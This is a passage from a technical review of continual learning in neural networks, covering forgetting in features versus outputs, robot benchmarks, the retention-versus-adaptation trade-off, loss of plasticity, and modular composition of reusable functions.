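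Their objection is that features have less to lose. A new output layer does fairly well on a task even before the network has trained on it, because the features already learned on other tasks are useful. Hess and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the gain:

$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{later}}}{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{after}}$ are the accuracy on a task just before and just after the network trains on it, and $a_{\text{later}}$ is the accuracy once the network has learned further tasks. Suppose accuracy with the network's own output layer rises from 0.20 (guessing among five classes) to 0.75 during training and later drops to 0.25. With a new output layer trained on the network's frozen features, accuracy on the same task rises from 0.60 to 0.71 and later drops to 0.61. The losses are 0.50 and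 0.10, but each is about 91% of the accuracy gained in training.

In experiments by Hess and colleagues, relative forgetting was about as bad in the features as in the outputs, except for the first few tasks, where the features kept part of the gain. To find out what the features had kept, they retrained the same network, leaving out one task at a time. By the end of the stream, a network that had trained on a task did almost no better on it than one that had skipped it. The surviving features were ones that the network also learns from the other tasks.

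Inamdar and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their networks recovered old tasks from a few examples much better than they learned unseen ones. The two results may be compatible, because Hess and colleagues gave the new output layer all of a task's training data, and an advantage with five examples can disappear with hundreds. Hess and colleagues also compared the same task with and without earlier training on it, which is a cleaner test than comparing old tasks with different, unseen ones.

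Features for the twentieth task improved without significant declines as the network learned the other 19, even though it was forgetting features specific to each task. General knowledge can therefore build up in a network that forgets. To find out whether it would build up faster without forgetting, Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after each task and combined the copies. The combination learned in exactly the same way but forgot nothing, and its features for the unseen task were substantially better. Ensembles often beat single networks for reasons unrelated to memory, so the difference may overstate the effect of forgetting. It is still evidence against treating forgetting and the build-up of general knowledge as separate issues.

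### Robots with pretrained models

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *LIBERO*, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. The learner receives a written instruction and imitates 50 human demonstrations of each task. Each of three ten-task groups varies one thing (the position of an object, the type of object or the goal), so researchers can see which kind of knowledge carries over. Plain sequential training generally beat replay, elastic weight consolidation and PackNet on forward transfer, which Liu and colleagues define as the average success rate during training on a new task. They do not subtract a fresh learner's score, so the measure reflects how well a method learns new tasks, whether or not it reuses earlier knowledge.

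Among the protective methods, the one that forgot less was often worse at learning new tasks. On ten long tasks, replay scored 0.48 on forward transfer and 0.32 on forgetting, while PackNet scored 0.22 and 0.08. But this depended on the network. When the researchers replaced its image-processing part with a vision transformer, replay scored 0.38 and 0.29, and PackNet scored 0.36 and 0.14. PackNet then forgot about half as much as replay and learned new tasks almost as well.

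Liu and colleagues also found that simple supervised pretraining on other robot tasks could make later learning worse. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* describes experiments on LIBERO tasks with much larger models. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, starting from a model pretrained on images and text from the internet. The experiments used replay with 1,000 stored steps per task, roughly a fifth of the data. Two pretrained models with about 3 billion weights had average success rates of 0.77 and 0.92 and almost no forgetting. Three small networks trained without such pretraining had success rates of 0.51 to 0.70 and forgetting of 0.13 to 0.25.

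To separate pretraining from size and design, the researchers trained one of the large models, Pi0, from three starting points. These are averages over three groups of tasks:

| Model | Average success rate | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0, pretrained on images, text and robot data | 0.86 | -0.03 |
| Pi0, pretrained on images and text | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Pi0, trained from scratch | 0.66 | -0.04 |
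| Small network | 0.68 | 0.19 |

Pi0 trained from scratch had the best forgetting score of the four. But it learned the tasks much less well than the pretrained versions, and the researchers point out that low forgetting can come from failing to learn new tasks. Poor learning can't be the whole explanation, because the small network learned about as much and forgot far more. Pi0's size probably helped too.

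Pretraining alone did not prevent forgetting. When the pretrained models were trained on two groups of tasks without replay, their success rates fell by 0.56 to 0.76 on average. Elastic weight consolidation hardly changed this, and it lowered one model's success rate on new tasks from 0.96 to 0.83. With only ten stored steps per task, the pretrained models lost most of their old skills, as the small networks did.

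Pi0 relearned lost skills quickly, recovering its earlier peak on a task in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while the small network needed between a third and almost twice the original number. When the researchers combined parts saved before and after a new task, replacing the image and language part with its later version hurt performance on the old task more than replacing the part that produces actions, so the forgetting did not appear to be mainly in the output layers.

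It is harder to tell from these experiments whether the robot tasks helped each other. The high success on new tasks could come almost entirely from pretraining, and the researchers did not test this by training a separate copy of the pretrained model on each task. Pretraining improved both retention and new learning, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. Access to all the old data may likewise have improved both in Chen and colleagues' image streams.

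### What retention is needed for

Old tasks can help a learner even after it has forgotten them. A network trained on robot tasks in sequence, with nothing to prevent forgetting, forgot almost all of them but still transferred a little to new ones, because its weights were a better starting point than random ones. Retention matters more when the useful knowledge is specific to one earlier task, such as a policy to explore with, because other tasks will not teach it again. Even then, retention is not enough, as PackNet kept every old skill but transferred no more than a network that kept almost none.

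The size of the effect is less certain. To measure it, researchers would have to change how much a network remembers without changing its data, its size or its ability to learn. Hess and colleagues' combined copies come closest, since each copy learned exactly as the network that forgets did, but together they are much larger than that network.

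## When keeping old knowledge hurts new learning

Suppose Mendez and Eaton's robot, which moved from a small apartment to a large house, never goes back. If it keeps training evenly on all its data after five years in the apartment and six months in the house, ten elevenths of that training still uses data from the apartment.

Most methods against forgetting assume that a good learner should come as close as possible to joint training on everything seen so far. Lanzillotta and colleagues dispute this in *To Retain or to Adapt?*. They accept that joint training suits a robot that gradually explores a large but stable world, but object to it when the world changes irreversibly, because old data then become less and less useful for predicting what comes next. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory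 Realignment*. If the old classes themselves change, training on a stored example may reinforce an answer that is no longer right.

### Scoring a learner while it learns

The usual objective looks back over all the tasks so far. Lanzillotta and colleagues use average lifelong error, an objective that Kumar and colleagues formalised in 2025, which scores the learner at every step on the next observation:

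$$\text{ALE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_n, o_{n+1})\big]$$

Here $\theta_n$ are the weights at step $n$, $o_{n+1}$ is the next observation, $\ell$ is the error on it, and $T$ is the number of steps in the learner's life. Slow learning hurts performance because the error at every step counts, while how well the learner remembers an old task matters only if that task returns. Computation is also limited, so time spent on old data leaves less for the current task.

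Lanzillotta and colleagues compare joint training with independent training, using the same number of updates and the same batch size for both. **Transfer efficiency** on a task is the average error of independent training minus that of joint training, so it is positive when the old data helped. It depends on two quantities.

**Instability**, $\mathcal{I}$, is how much worse joint training does on the current task than independent training once both have converged. It is positive when tasks conflict and a single network has to compromise between them. **Transient error**, $\delta$, is a learner's average excess error on the way to its own final level. It is usually larger for independent training, which starts each task from scratch. Transfer efficiency is then

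$$\text{TE} = (\delta_{\text{ind}} - \delta_{\text{joint}}) - \mathcal{I}$$

Most of the transient error comes early in a task, so its average shrinks as the task gets longer, while instability stays the same. Let $\Delta$ be the transient error added up over a whole task. If instability is positive, the advantage of joint training runs out at the **critical task duration**:

$$N^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{ind}} - \Delta_{\text{joint}}}{\mathcal{I}}$$

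Suppose $\Delta$ is 300 for independent training and 60 for joint training, and instability is 0.04. The break-even point is $240/0.04 = 6{,}000$ steps. With tasks of 3,000 steps, joint training reduces transient error by $240/3{,}000 = 0.08$ and loses 0.04 to instability, so transfer efficiency is +0.04. With tasks of 12,000 steps, it reduces transient error by only 0.02, so transfer efficiency is -0.02.

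The derivation requires only that both learners converge, so that $\Delta$ grows more slowly than the length of the task. If instability is zero or negative, there is no break-even point. The result fits the finding that, for language models learning Python, pretraining helped most when Python data were scarce.

### Photographs, unrelated datasets and robots

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested these ideas on three streams. The scores below are averaged over all of training, including the early steps of each task.

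| Stream | Length of each task | Independent training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR photographs, one task per year | 3,000 steps | 0.465 | 0.681 |
| | 6,000 steps | 0.562 | 0.713 |
| | 9,000 steps | 0.610 | 0.720 |
| | 12,000 steps | 0.641 | 0.732 |
| Five unrelated image datasets | 3,000 steps | 0.470 | 0.430 |
| Ten robot tasks | 500 epochs | 0.514 | 0.274 |

On CLEAR, joint training had lower error than independent training at every task length. At 3,000 steps, about 0.148 of its 0.216 lead came from smaller transient error, and most of the rest arose because the independent networks had not finished learning when the task ended. By 12,000 steps, both reached almost the same final error, and the lead had narrowed to 0.09. With instability near zero, the formula predicts that the lead will shrink towards zero without changing sign, so we can use CLEAR to test whether the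 lead narrows, but not where the two methods break even.

The five unrelated datasets show cars, aircraft, textures, dishes and pets. Joint training did slightly worse on them, perhaps partly because all five tasks shared one output layer. Each task had 30 classes, and the same output stood for a car model in one task and a breed of pet in another. Separate output layers would probably have reduced the conflict.

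The robot results have a very large spread, ±0.318 for independent training and ±0.353 for joint training, and both figures are larger than the gap between the two methods. The tasks varied a lot in difficulty, and even agents trained on a single task never solved some of them. The joint agent also divided its practice evenly among all the tasks it had met, so by the tenth task only about a tenth of its new experience came from the task it was being scored on.

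Training pairs of robot tasks together often affected the two tasks differently. Closing a drawer improved when trained with almost every other task, while pushing an object got worse with most of them. A negative average for the whole stream can therefore hide tasks that benefit from others, and a good order of tasks could exploit these benefits.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also varied instability directly by giving some CIFAR-10 images new wrong labels in each task. Instability was 0.014 with 10% of the images mislabeled, 0.047 with 30% and 0.137 with 50%. As instability rose, transfer efficiency fell by a similar amount at every task length, as the formula predicts.

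Joint training did not start ahead and then fall behind in any of the three main streams. On the unrelated datasets and the robot tasks, it was already behind at the reported length, and Lanzillotta and colleagues infer that the break-even point lies below the shortest length they tested. They did see this reversal in simulations of simple linear learners. No task returned in any of the three streams, so a learner could forget everything without being penalized.

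The comparison also leaves out plain sequential training, which carries over old weights but no old data. In the robot experiments of Wołczyk and colleagues, sequential training still learned new tasks faster than a fresh agent. It might beat both methods in this comparison, which would mean that it is worth keeping the old weights without the old data.

### Training for the tasks to come

Lanzillotta and colleagues propose that a learner should predict its future tasks and train on data that match the prediction. In this view, joint training amounts to predicting that future tasks will be a mixture of past ones, and independent training amounts to predicting nothing beyond the current task. A window method, which trains on the most recent $W$ tasks, falls between the two.

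How many recent tasks a learner should use depends on how the tasks change. In a simple model where each task has one best setting of the weights, Lanzillotta and colleagues proved that the learner should use all past tasks if those settings stay within a fixed region. If the settings move steadily in one direction, it should use only the current task. If they wander at random, the best number of tasks is somewhere in between.

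In simulations of the random case, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 when it lasted ten, 2 when it lasted 100, and 1 when it lasted 1,000. Longer tasks supply enough new data to make old data unnecessary. The window method matched or beat both joint and independent training at all four lengths. However, the researchers calculated the window from the true speed of the drift, which a real learner would have to estimate.

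The proofs about windows cover only these simple losses, and Lanzillotta and colleagues have not tested the window method on the image or robot streams. They say they have shown that full retention is not always best, which is weaker than saying it is harmful. They also accept joint training as the right standard when memory matters more than current performance.

A window is a crude prediction of which knowledge will be useful because it selects knowledge by age. A robot that trained only on recent data would forget the apartment's floor plan, which it no longer needs, but it might also forget how to recognise plates, which it still needs. Lanzillotta and colleagues mention richer predictions, such as replay that favours useful old data, but leave them to future work.

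### When every old task still counts

The proof by Knoblauch and colleagues that a learner needs perfect memory to avoid all forgetting seems to contradict the case for forgetting.

The two-weight model shows why this takes so much memory. Any two weights that add up to 2 solve task A, so the solutions form a line. If the next task requires $w_1 = 0$, the weights that solve both tasks are $(0,2)$, and if it requires $w_1 = 5$, they are $(5,-3)$. A learner that remembers only the point it found, $(1,1)$, cannot work out either answer. The learner cannot know in advance which point on the line it will need, so it has to remember the whole line.

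A learner can have perfect memory in this sense without storing all the data. It must be able to reconstruct every solution that is still possible, but if no task could ever distinguish between certain solutions, it needs only one of them. In the example, one stored input and its target are enough to recover the line.

The theorem also requires the possible tasks to be varied enough to single out any setting of the weights. If the learner knew that every later task would require $w_1 = 0$, remembering $(0,2)$ would be enough. Knowing what future tasks have in common can therefore reduce the memory a learner needs.

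The two results differ mainly in whether performance on past tasks still counts. Knoblauch and colleagues require the learner to remain good at all of them, while average lifelong error measures only performance on the current task. A robot that has permanently left an apartment will never be tested there again, so remembering the floor plan does not lower its average lifelong error.

They also differ in whether the tasks are compatible. Under Knoblauch and colleagues' definition, never forgetting is possible only if some setting of the weights satisfies every task. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' simple model, instability is zero when all tasks share the same best solution, and joint training then keeps its head start. Retaining old knowledge hurts new learning when a single network has to compromise between tasks, or when practising old tasks uses up computation that the new one needs.

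### Loss of plasticity

Old learning can also get in the way when a learner makes no attempt to retain it. After long training, a network may become worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They created a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 classes give about half a million possible pairs, and the tasks do not get harder over time, so falling accuracy means the network is getting worse at learning.

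Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which can learn only weighted sums of its inputs, and some did worse. A preprint of the same research, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

Another experiment shows that the problem is separate from forgetting. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on five classes of CIFAR-100 and added five more at a time until it had all 100, while it continued to train on all the data from the old classes. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The network trained in stages did better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and its final accuracy was 5% lower.

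In reinforcement learning, the data can change even if the environment does not, because the agent's behaviour changes. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode.

In these networks, the weights had grown, many units had become almost inactive, and the remaining units had become less varied. L2 regularisation, which keeps weights small by penalising large ones, let networks go on improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. The best method was continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of little-used units to random values at each training step.

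These remedies may not suit a learner that must also retain old skills. L2 regularisation pulls weights towards zero, whereas elastic weight consolidation pulls them towards the values that old tasks need. Reinitialising a unit that the current task hardly uses may also damage an earlier task that depends on it. Dohare and colleagues scored networks only on the current task or kept training them on the old data, so their experiments do not measure how much the remedies make a network forget.

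### Remedies that combine several causes

Lyle et al. (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, present evidence that plasticity loss has several independent causes and that treating only one is not always enough. They found that layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, worked well together with weight decay, which shrinks the weights. Dohare and colleagues had found that normalisation made plasticity loss worse, but the two results may be compatible if normalisation helps only when something else limits the weights.

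In a network with normalisation, the effect of a training step depends on its size relative to the weights, so learning slows as the weights grow. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that keeping this relative step size from falling too far reduces plasticity loss, and that raising it again can restore much of the network's early ability to learn useful features.

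*The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang et al., 2025) distinguishes networks that can no longer fit new training data from those that fit it well but do progressively worse on test data. Training accuracy would not reveal the second problem. Evidence in *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) suggests that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity, but they can represent only linear functions. The paper tests a remedy that tries to preserve some of this linearity in networks that can also represent nonlinear functions.

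### How general the problem is

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that the usual tests exaggerate the problem because they change tasks abruptly. One common test gives the same images new random labels in every task. When Liu and Mou ran it with handwritten digits, a network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks.

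They then made the changes gradual by fading out the old labels before fading in the new ones. With steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, while an abrupt switch caused a large drop after about 20 tasks. They also tried mixing examples from the old and new tasks in shifting proportions, which worked well on artificial language tasks. This mixing is a form of replay, used here to help the network learn the next task.

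Word meanings often change gradually, as when "sick" came to mean "cool" while keeping its older sense. Other changes are abrupt, such as moving house or, in Liu and Mou's example, putting a robot in a new environment.

Gradual change does not remove the problem entirely. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, repeating the cycle many times with fresh text. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of each model learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight.

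At first, the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, by more than 1.5% in the largest. Eventually every model got worse, and smaller ones did so sooner. The researchers estimated when the decline starts:

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and $T$ counts blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. If the formula is extended to a billion weights, the decline would start at about 1.8 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues had earlier found that models of that size became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens. The match is encouraging, but the formula comes from noisy measurements, and the prediction is for a model three times larger than any used to fit it.

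Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a loss of plasticity in three small models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. One model took 475 billion tokens to become worse at learning than it was at the first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. Abrupt change therefore seems to speed up the loss without being its only cause. The effect on language models was also much smaller than the collapse on random labels, so loss of plasticity can vary greatly in severity.

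### Unlearning on purpose

Wang, Benavides-Prado and Koh (2026) argue in *Detect, Decide, Unlearn* that a learner should sometimes forget deliberately. Their method, DEDUCE, checks for negative transfer, for instance by looking for conflicting gradients. If it finds any, a local module filters out outdated knowledge before the network learns the new task. A global module also periodically frees capacity so that the network can keep learning.

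DEDUCE improved overall accuracy by up to 4.55% on average over the best competing methods. This measure combines old and new tasks, so it doesn't show on its own how much DEDUCE helped the network learn new ones.

Knowledge can also interfere with the current task without being outdated. The apartment's floor plan may interfere while the robot learns its way around the house, but the robot will need it again if the family moves back. A learner with enough storage could save a copy of its network before unlearning anything, so that it could recover the skill if it needed it later.

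## The argument for reuse by composition

A robot that moves from an apartment to a house could save a copy of its whole network before unlearning the apartment. The copy would store the apartment's floor plan and the plate detector together, although the robot needs only the plate detector in the house. If its knowledge were stored in separate parts, the robot could drop the floor plan and keep using the detector. Mendez and Eaton argue for storing knowledge this way, as self-contained functions that a learner combines differently for each task. They compare this to programming, where small functions combine into large programs.

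### Tasks as paths through shared functions

Mendez and Eaton take their definition from a 2019 paper by Chang and colleagues. The solution to task $t$ is a chain of functions, each of which receives the output of the one before:

$$f^{(t)}(x) = F^{(t)}_n\big(\cdots F^{(t)}_2\big(F^{(t)}_1(x)\big)\big)$$

This is true of any function, since a chain can have a single link. The real assumption is that every task the learner might meet, including future ones, takes its links from the same set of $k$ functions:

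$$F^{(t)}_i \in \{F_1, \dots, F_k\} \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and } i$$

One can draw this as a graph, with an arrow from one function to another if the output of the first feeds the second. A task's solution is then a path from its input to its output, and some tasks have several such paths.

In Mendez and Eaton's example, a learner must count the cats in an image, locate the largest cat, locate the largest dog, and count the dogs. Four functions are enough for all four tasks: detect cats, detect dogs, locate the largest, and count. If the learner finds general versions of these functions while learning the first three tasks, it can count dogs by connecting the dog detector to the counter, without learning anything new. Similarly, a system that translates English to Spanish and Spanish to Italian can also translate English to Italian.

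Separate networks for the four tasks would have to learn cat detection twice. One shared network might learn it once, but nothing forces it to, and the cat detector would be hard to take out and connect to something else. A weighted sum of whole models, as in ELLA, can blend the solutions of similar tasks, but adding the output of a cat counter to the output of a dog locator does not give the number of dogs. Functional composition also differs from chaining skills in time, as when a robot finds a stapler and then delivers it, because every function on a path contributes to each answer, while only one skill in a chain is active at a time.

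### The counting argument

Suppose a network has 12 stages with 2 modules at each, or 24 modules in total. A path picks one module per stage, which gives $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible solutions. Using 4,096 separate networks of the same depth would take 49,152 modules. In general, $m$ modules at each of $d$ stages make $md$ modules and $m^d$ solutions, so the number of modules needed can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of tasks. The learner must also record each task's path, which takes 12 bits per task, or about 6 kilobytes for 4,096 tasks.

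Logarithmic growth is the best case because a learner may meet tasks that its modules cannot solve. For example, the random tasks in the memory proof by Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng have no common part to store.

When a new task arrives, a learner may have to search all 4,096 candidate solutions. At one minute per candidate, this would take almost three days, even if the 24 modules already worked perfectly. If any module could go at any stage, there would be $24^{12}$ candidates, or about $3.7 \times 10^{16}$. *Lifelong Machine Learning Of Functionally Compositional Structures* (Mendez, 2022) attributes much of the difficulty of learning compositional solutions to this combinatorial search. More combinations let a learner solve more tasks but make the right combination harder to find.

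### What the argument depends on

Mendez and Eaton expect composition to bring more transfer, less forgetting and slower growth of memory. These benefits depend on five premises.

| Premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Tasks share subproblems | Almost nothing transfers, and each task needs new modules, so memory grows as it does with separate networks |
| The learner can learn good parts from little data | Early modules are poor, and later tasks inherit their flaws |
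| Parts still work in new combinations | Each combination needs its own version of a part, so the learner saves neither data nor memory |
| The learner can find the right combination cheaply | Reusing old parts costs more than training a new network |
| The learner can improve a part without breaking the tasks that use it | It must either keep every part as it first learned it or forget |

Mendez and Eaton acknowledge that the first premise can fail. Composition is a bias, a built-in assumption about the tasks, and it can hurt performance when the tasks don't fit. A learner restricted to its 24 modules might solve an unusual task worse than a fresh network would. Mendez and Eaton place composition between full sharing, where one network does everything, and no sharing. Real tasks probably lie at various points in between, and many need specialised knowledge. How a learner could work out how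 much to share is still an open problem.

### Learning the parts and their arrangement

Knowing how a task divides into parts can greatly reduce the data needed to learn it. Suppose a function has ten inputs, each with ten values, which gives $10^{10}$ combinations, far too many to see. If the function is a sum of five smaller functions of two inputs each, each part has only 100 combinations. Every example involves all five parts, so adding more parts need not require many more examples. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes controlled tests in which a constant number of examples was enough even with many inputs, as long as the network's modules matched the structure of the task.

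Ordinary training often fails to find that structure. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 small models on artificial data. Each example contained some numbers and a code for the rule to apply to them, such as a particular weighted sum. There were between 2 and 32 rules. The modular networks had one module per rule and learned how much weight to give each module's output. For comparison, they also built networks in which the rule's code switched on the correct module directly.

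These networks with the correct assignment usually did best, especially when there were many rules. Modular networks that had to learn the assignment only slightly outperformed single networks. Some of their modules were hardly ever used while others handled several rules, and this imbalance grew with the number of rules. Lack of data cannot explain the result, because the models saw new examples at every training step. The networks also did not have to learn an order for the modules, as functional composition usually requires, because the modules were alternatives rather than successive steps.

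*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) reports a similar problem in a test on sine waves, where an ordinary modular network did worse than a single network. A modular network did better than both when a special learning rule first matched each module to one component of the task. This suggests that modules can be very useful, but that a learner may need help finding out what each one should do.

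In *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) studied when a learner can, in principle, recover the modules from data. Their learner is trained on demonstrations from a teacher network built from known modules. They proved that the learner can recover the modules, up to a linear transformation, without seeing all of the exponentially many combinations. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every module appears in training, and that no group of modules is always used separately from the rest.

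To see why that last condition matters, suppose a learner has only counted cats and located the largest dog. It has used all four functions, but the counter has never received anything from the dog detector. If the cat detector marks cats with bright spots and the dog detector marks dogs with dark ones, a counter of bright spots will find no dogs. Learning to locate the largest cat encourages the detectors to use the same format, because the locating function must then work with both. This is not guaranteed, since the locating function could learn to read both formats. The theorem is about networks whose weights are sums of modules, so it does not directly cover chains of functions like these.

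*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) describes the same kind of gap in learning facts. Suppose a network learns that Ada's mother is Bea, that Bea's brother is Carl, and that Dan's uncle is Ed. These facts include all three relations but don't show that a mother's brother is an uncle. The additional fact that Ada's uncle is Carl would connect the relations.

### Whether ordinary networks reuse parts

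If networks developed reusable parts by themselves, designers would not need to build modules. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested whether they do by training a network, freezing its weights, and searching for the smallest set of weights that could still do one particular job.

One network learned to add and multiply, using the same inputs and outputs for both, and it specialised by using largely different weights for the two operations in its hidden layers. Other networks learned to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$ (modulo 100), with separate inputs and outputs for each. A single adder would have been enough, but the networks learned addition twice. When the researchers removed all the weights needed for the first sum, accuracy on the second was still 94% in a simple feedforward network and 100% in a recurrent one, where guessing would score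 1%.

Csordás and colleagues found the same lack of reuse in a lifelong setting. They trained a network on a series of tasks, each with handwritten digits scrambled in a different way, and froze the weights that each task used. They reset the first layer for each task, so the network only had to learn to unscramble the pixels and could have reused the later layers, but it mostly used new weights until none were left. When they started each task with a strong bias toward old weights, the tasks shared many more weights in the later layers.

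The experiments suggest that routing information is hard for networks. To reuse an adder, a network must bring each pair of numbers to it in the same form and then send the answer to the right place, but the weights that carry the information also tend to change it. The experiments do not show that networks are unable to reuse parts, because the double-addition network had enough room and data for two adders, so training did not reward it for learning only one.

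SCAN, a test of simple commands such as "jump twice", gave stronger evidence that networks can solve a compositional problem in a non-compositional way. Csordás and colleagues first trained networks on all kinds of commands. They then kept only the weights needed for a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while the other actions also appeared in combinations. If the network had one rule for "twice", the remaining weights should also have handled "jump twice", but they often failed on commands like this. In a recurrent network, this selection removed almost half of the output weights for jumping. The network had apparently learned separate weights for particular combinations.

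*One Network Fits All?* (Agarwala, Das and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single two-layer network can learn many unrelated tasks together, which seems to make modules less necessary. If the codes that identify the tasks are well separated, the data needed grows with the sum of what the tasks would need individually. Other codes can require much more data. If the network must follow a decision tree of depth $h$ over $d$ attributes to identify the task, the data needed grows roughly as $d^h$. With a depth of three and ten attributes, that is a factor of about 1,000 to tell eight tasks apart.

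Mendez and Eaton describe this result as somewhat at odds with the evidence for modules, but the conflict is small. Agarwala and colleagues studied whether tasks interfere when a network learns them all at once, and needing as much data as learning the tasks separately means that the tasks are not helping each other. Their study leaves open whether a network could reuse the simple programs it has learned.

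### Composition without modules

Networks without designed modules can learn to combine familiar parts in new ways. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on a constantly changing stream of compositional tasks so that it practised combining known components. They report that it did so as systematically as people do. Their training targeted this skill directly, whereas ordinary training rewards only correct answers on the tasks at hand.

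Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that even ordinary training can produce networks that generalize to new combinations of known parts, if there are enough tasks and the network is big enough. They built each task by summing a few weight matrices from a shared set, then trained plain feedforward networks on some combinations and tested them on others. With 16 matrices in the set and up to three per task, the networks' outputs explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct answers on unseen combinations. This held for six ways of specifying the task, including a written instruction and a handful of examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

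Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate all of these tasks with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially many. A large network may therefore learn the compositional solution because it is simpler. The result contrasts with a 2023 paper by Schug and colleagues, which reported that modular networks generalised to new combinations and monolithic ones did not. Schug and Akram worked on both papers.

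Scaling up does not remove the need for varied training data. Redhardt and colleagues note that a network generally fails on tasks that use a module absent from its training. For images, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training on a greater variety of combinations helped, but more data without more variety was not enough. It also reports that the pretrained image models DINO and CLIP did better than chance on new combinations but were far from reliable.

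Recent work on large models points the same way. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) cites research by Yuan and colleagues in which language models trained with reinforcement learning learned new skills by composing old ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that basic skills did not transfer strongly to harder tasks that also needed skills the model had not practised. For example, practice on one-dimensional data structures helped little with structures for points in a plane. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) cites evidence that robot models that follow written instructions can struggle to combine learned skills in new ways.

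These results weaken the claim that composition needs separate modules, but they don't give a lifelong learner everything it needs. Redhardt and colleagues' networks trained on many combinations together, whereas a lifelong learner trains on tasks in sequence and may go a long time without seeing a combination that connects two parts. Mendez and Eaton also argue that without explicit modules it is hard to add a new component later or improve an old one separately.

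### Improving a part that many tasks use

Dividing a learner into modules does not by itself make updates safe. If the learner with 24 modules updates all 12 on one task's path, the change could affect 4,094 of the other 4,095 paths, since only one of them uses none of the updated modules. Mendez and Eaton expect modular updates to be safer than this because a task should use only a small part of what the learner knows.

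A larger library of modules reduces the risk of forgetting, but it also leaves less to transfer and makes the search over paths harder. With 100 modules at each stage, a path uses 1% of them, and two random paths share at least one module only about 11% of the time. Each module then gets training data from fewer tasks, and the number of possible paths rises to $10^{24}$.

Sharing a module can also help old tasks. If the learner sees more dogs and its dog detector improves, it will locate and count dogs better. But the update does harm if it changes the detector's output into a form the counter cannot use. Whether a learner can get the improvement without the damage depends on how it trains the modules, not only on having them.

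### Measuring compositionality

According to Mendez and Eaton, measuring how compositional a solution is remains a largely unsolved problem, partly because researchers define composition in different ways. Their paper describes a 2019 measure by Andreas of how well one can approximate a model's output on a complex input by combining simpler pieces. Models that scored higher generalised better, but the correlation was small. Csordás and colleagues' method tests reuse more directly, though the researcher must already know which functions to look for.

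Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, proposed a measure that does not need this knowledge. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They take a representation $Z$, such as a layer's activations on many images, and describe each activation pattern by a "sentence" of discrete symbols. A function $f$ turns the sentences $W$ back into activations. The measure is

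$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)}$$

where $K(Z)$ is the length of the whole description and $K(Z \mid W)$ is the length of what remains once the sentences are known, namely the function $f$ and any corrections to its errors.

Suppose the whole description takes 1,000 bits. If 900 of them describe the sentences and 100 describe a simple function and its errors, then $C = 1{,}000/100 = 10$. If the sentences take 100 bits and the function is a table of arbitrary meanings that takes 900, then $C \approx 1.1$. A high score means that the representation can express many things by applying a simple rule to combinations of parts.

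Nobody can compute this score exactly, because that would require searching exponentially many descriptions, but Elmoznino and colleagues show how to estimate it. Estimating it is easier when the sentences are given in advance, as they are for a human language. However, the score describes a single representation and does not measure whether different tasks reuse the same functions, so two networks could both score highly even if each had learned its own dog detector.

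## Learning reusable modules from a sequence of tasks

A learner that has all its tasks at once can try a module in many of them before settling on it, and can revise the modules and their arrangement together. A learner that receives tasks one at a time has to settle on modules after seeing only a few tasks, and any later change to a module affects every task that already uses it.

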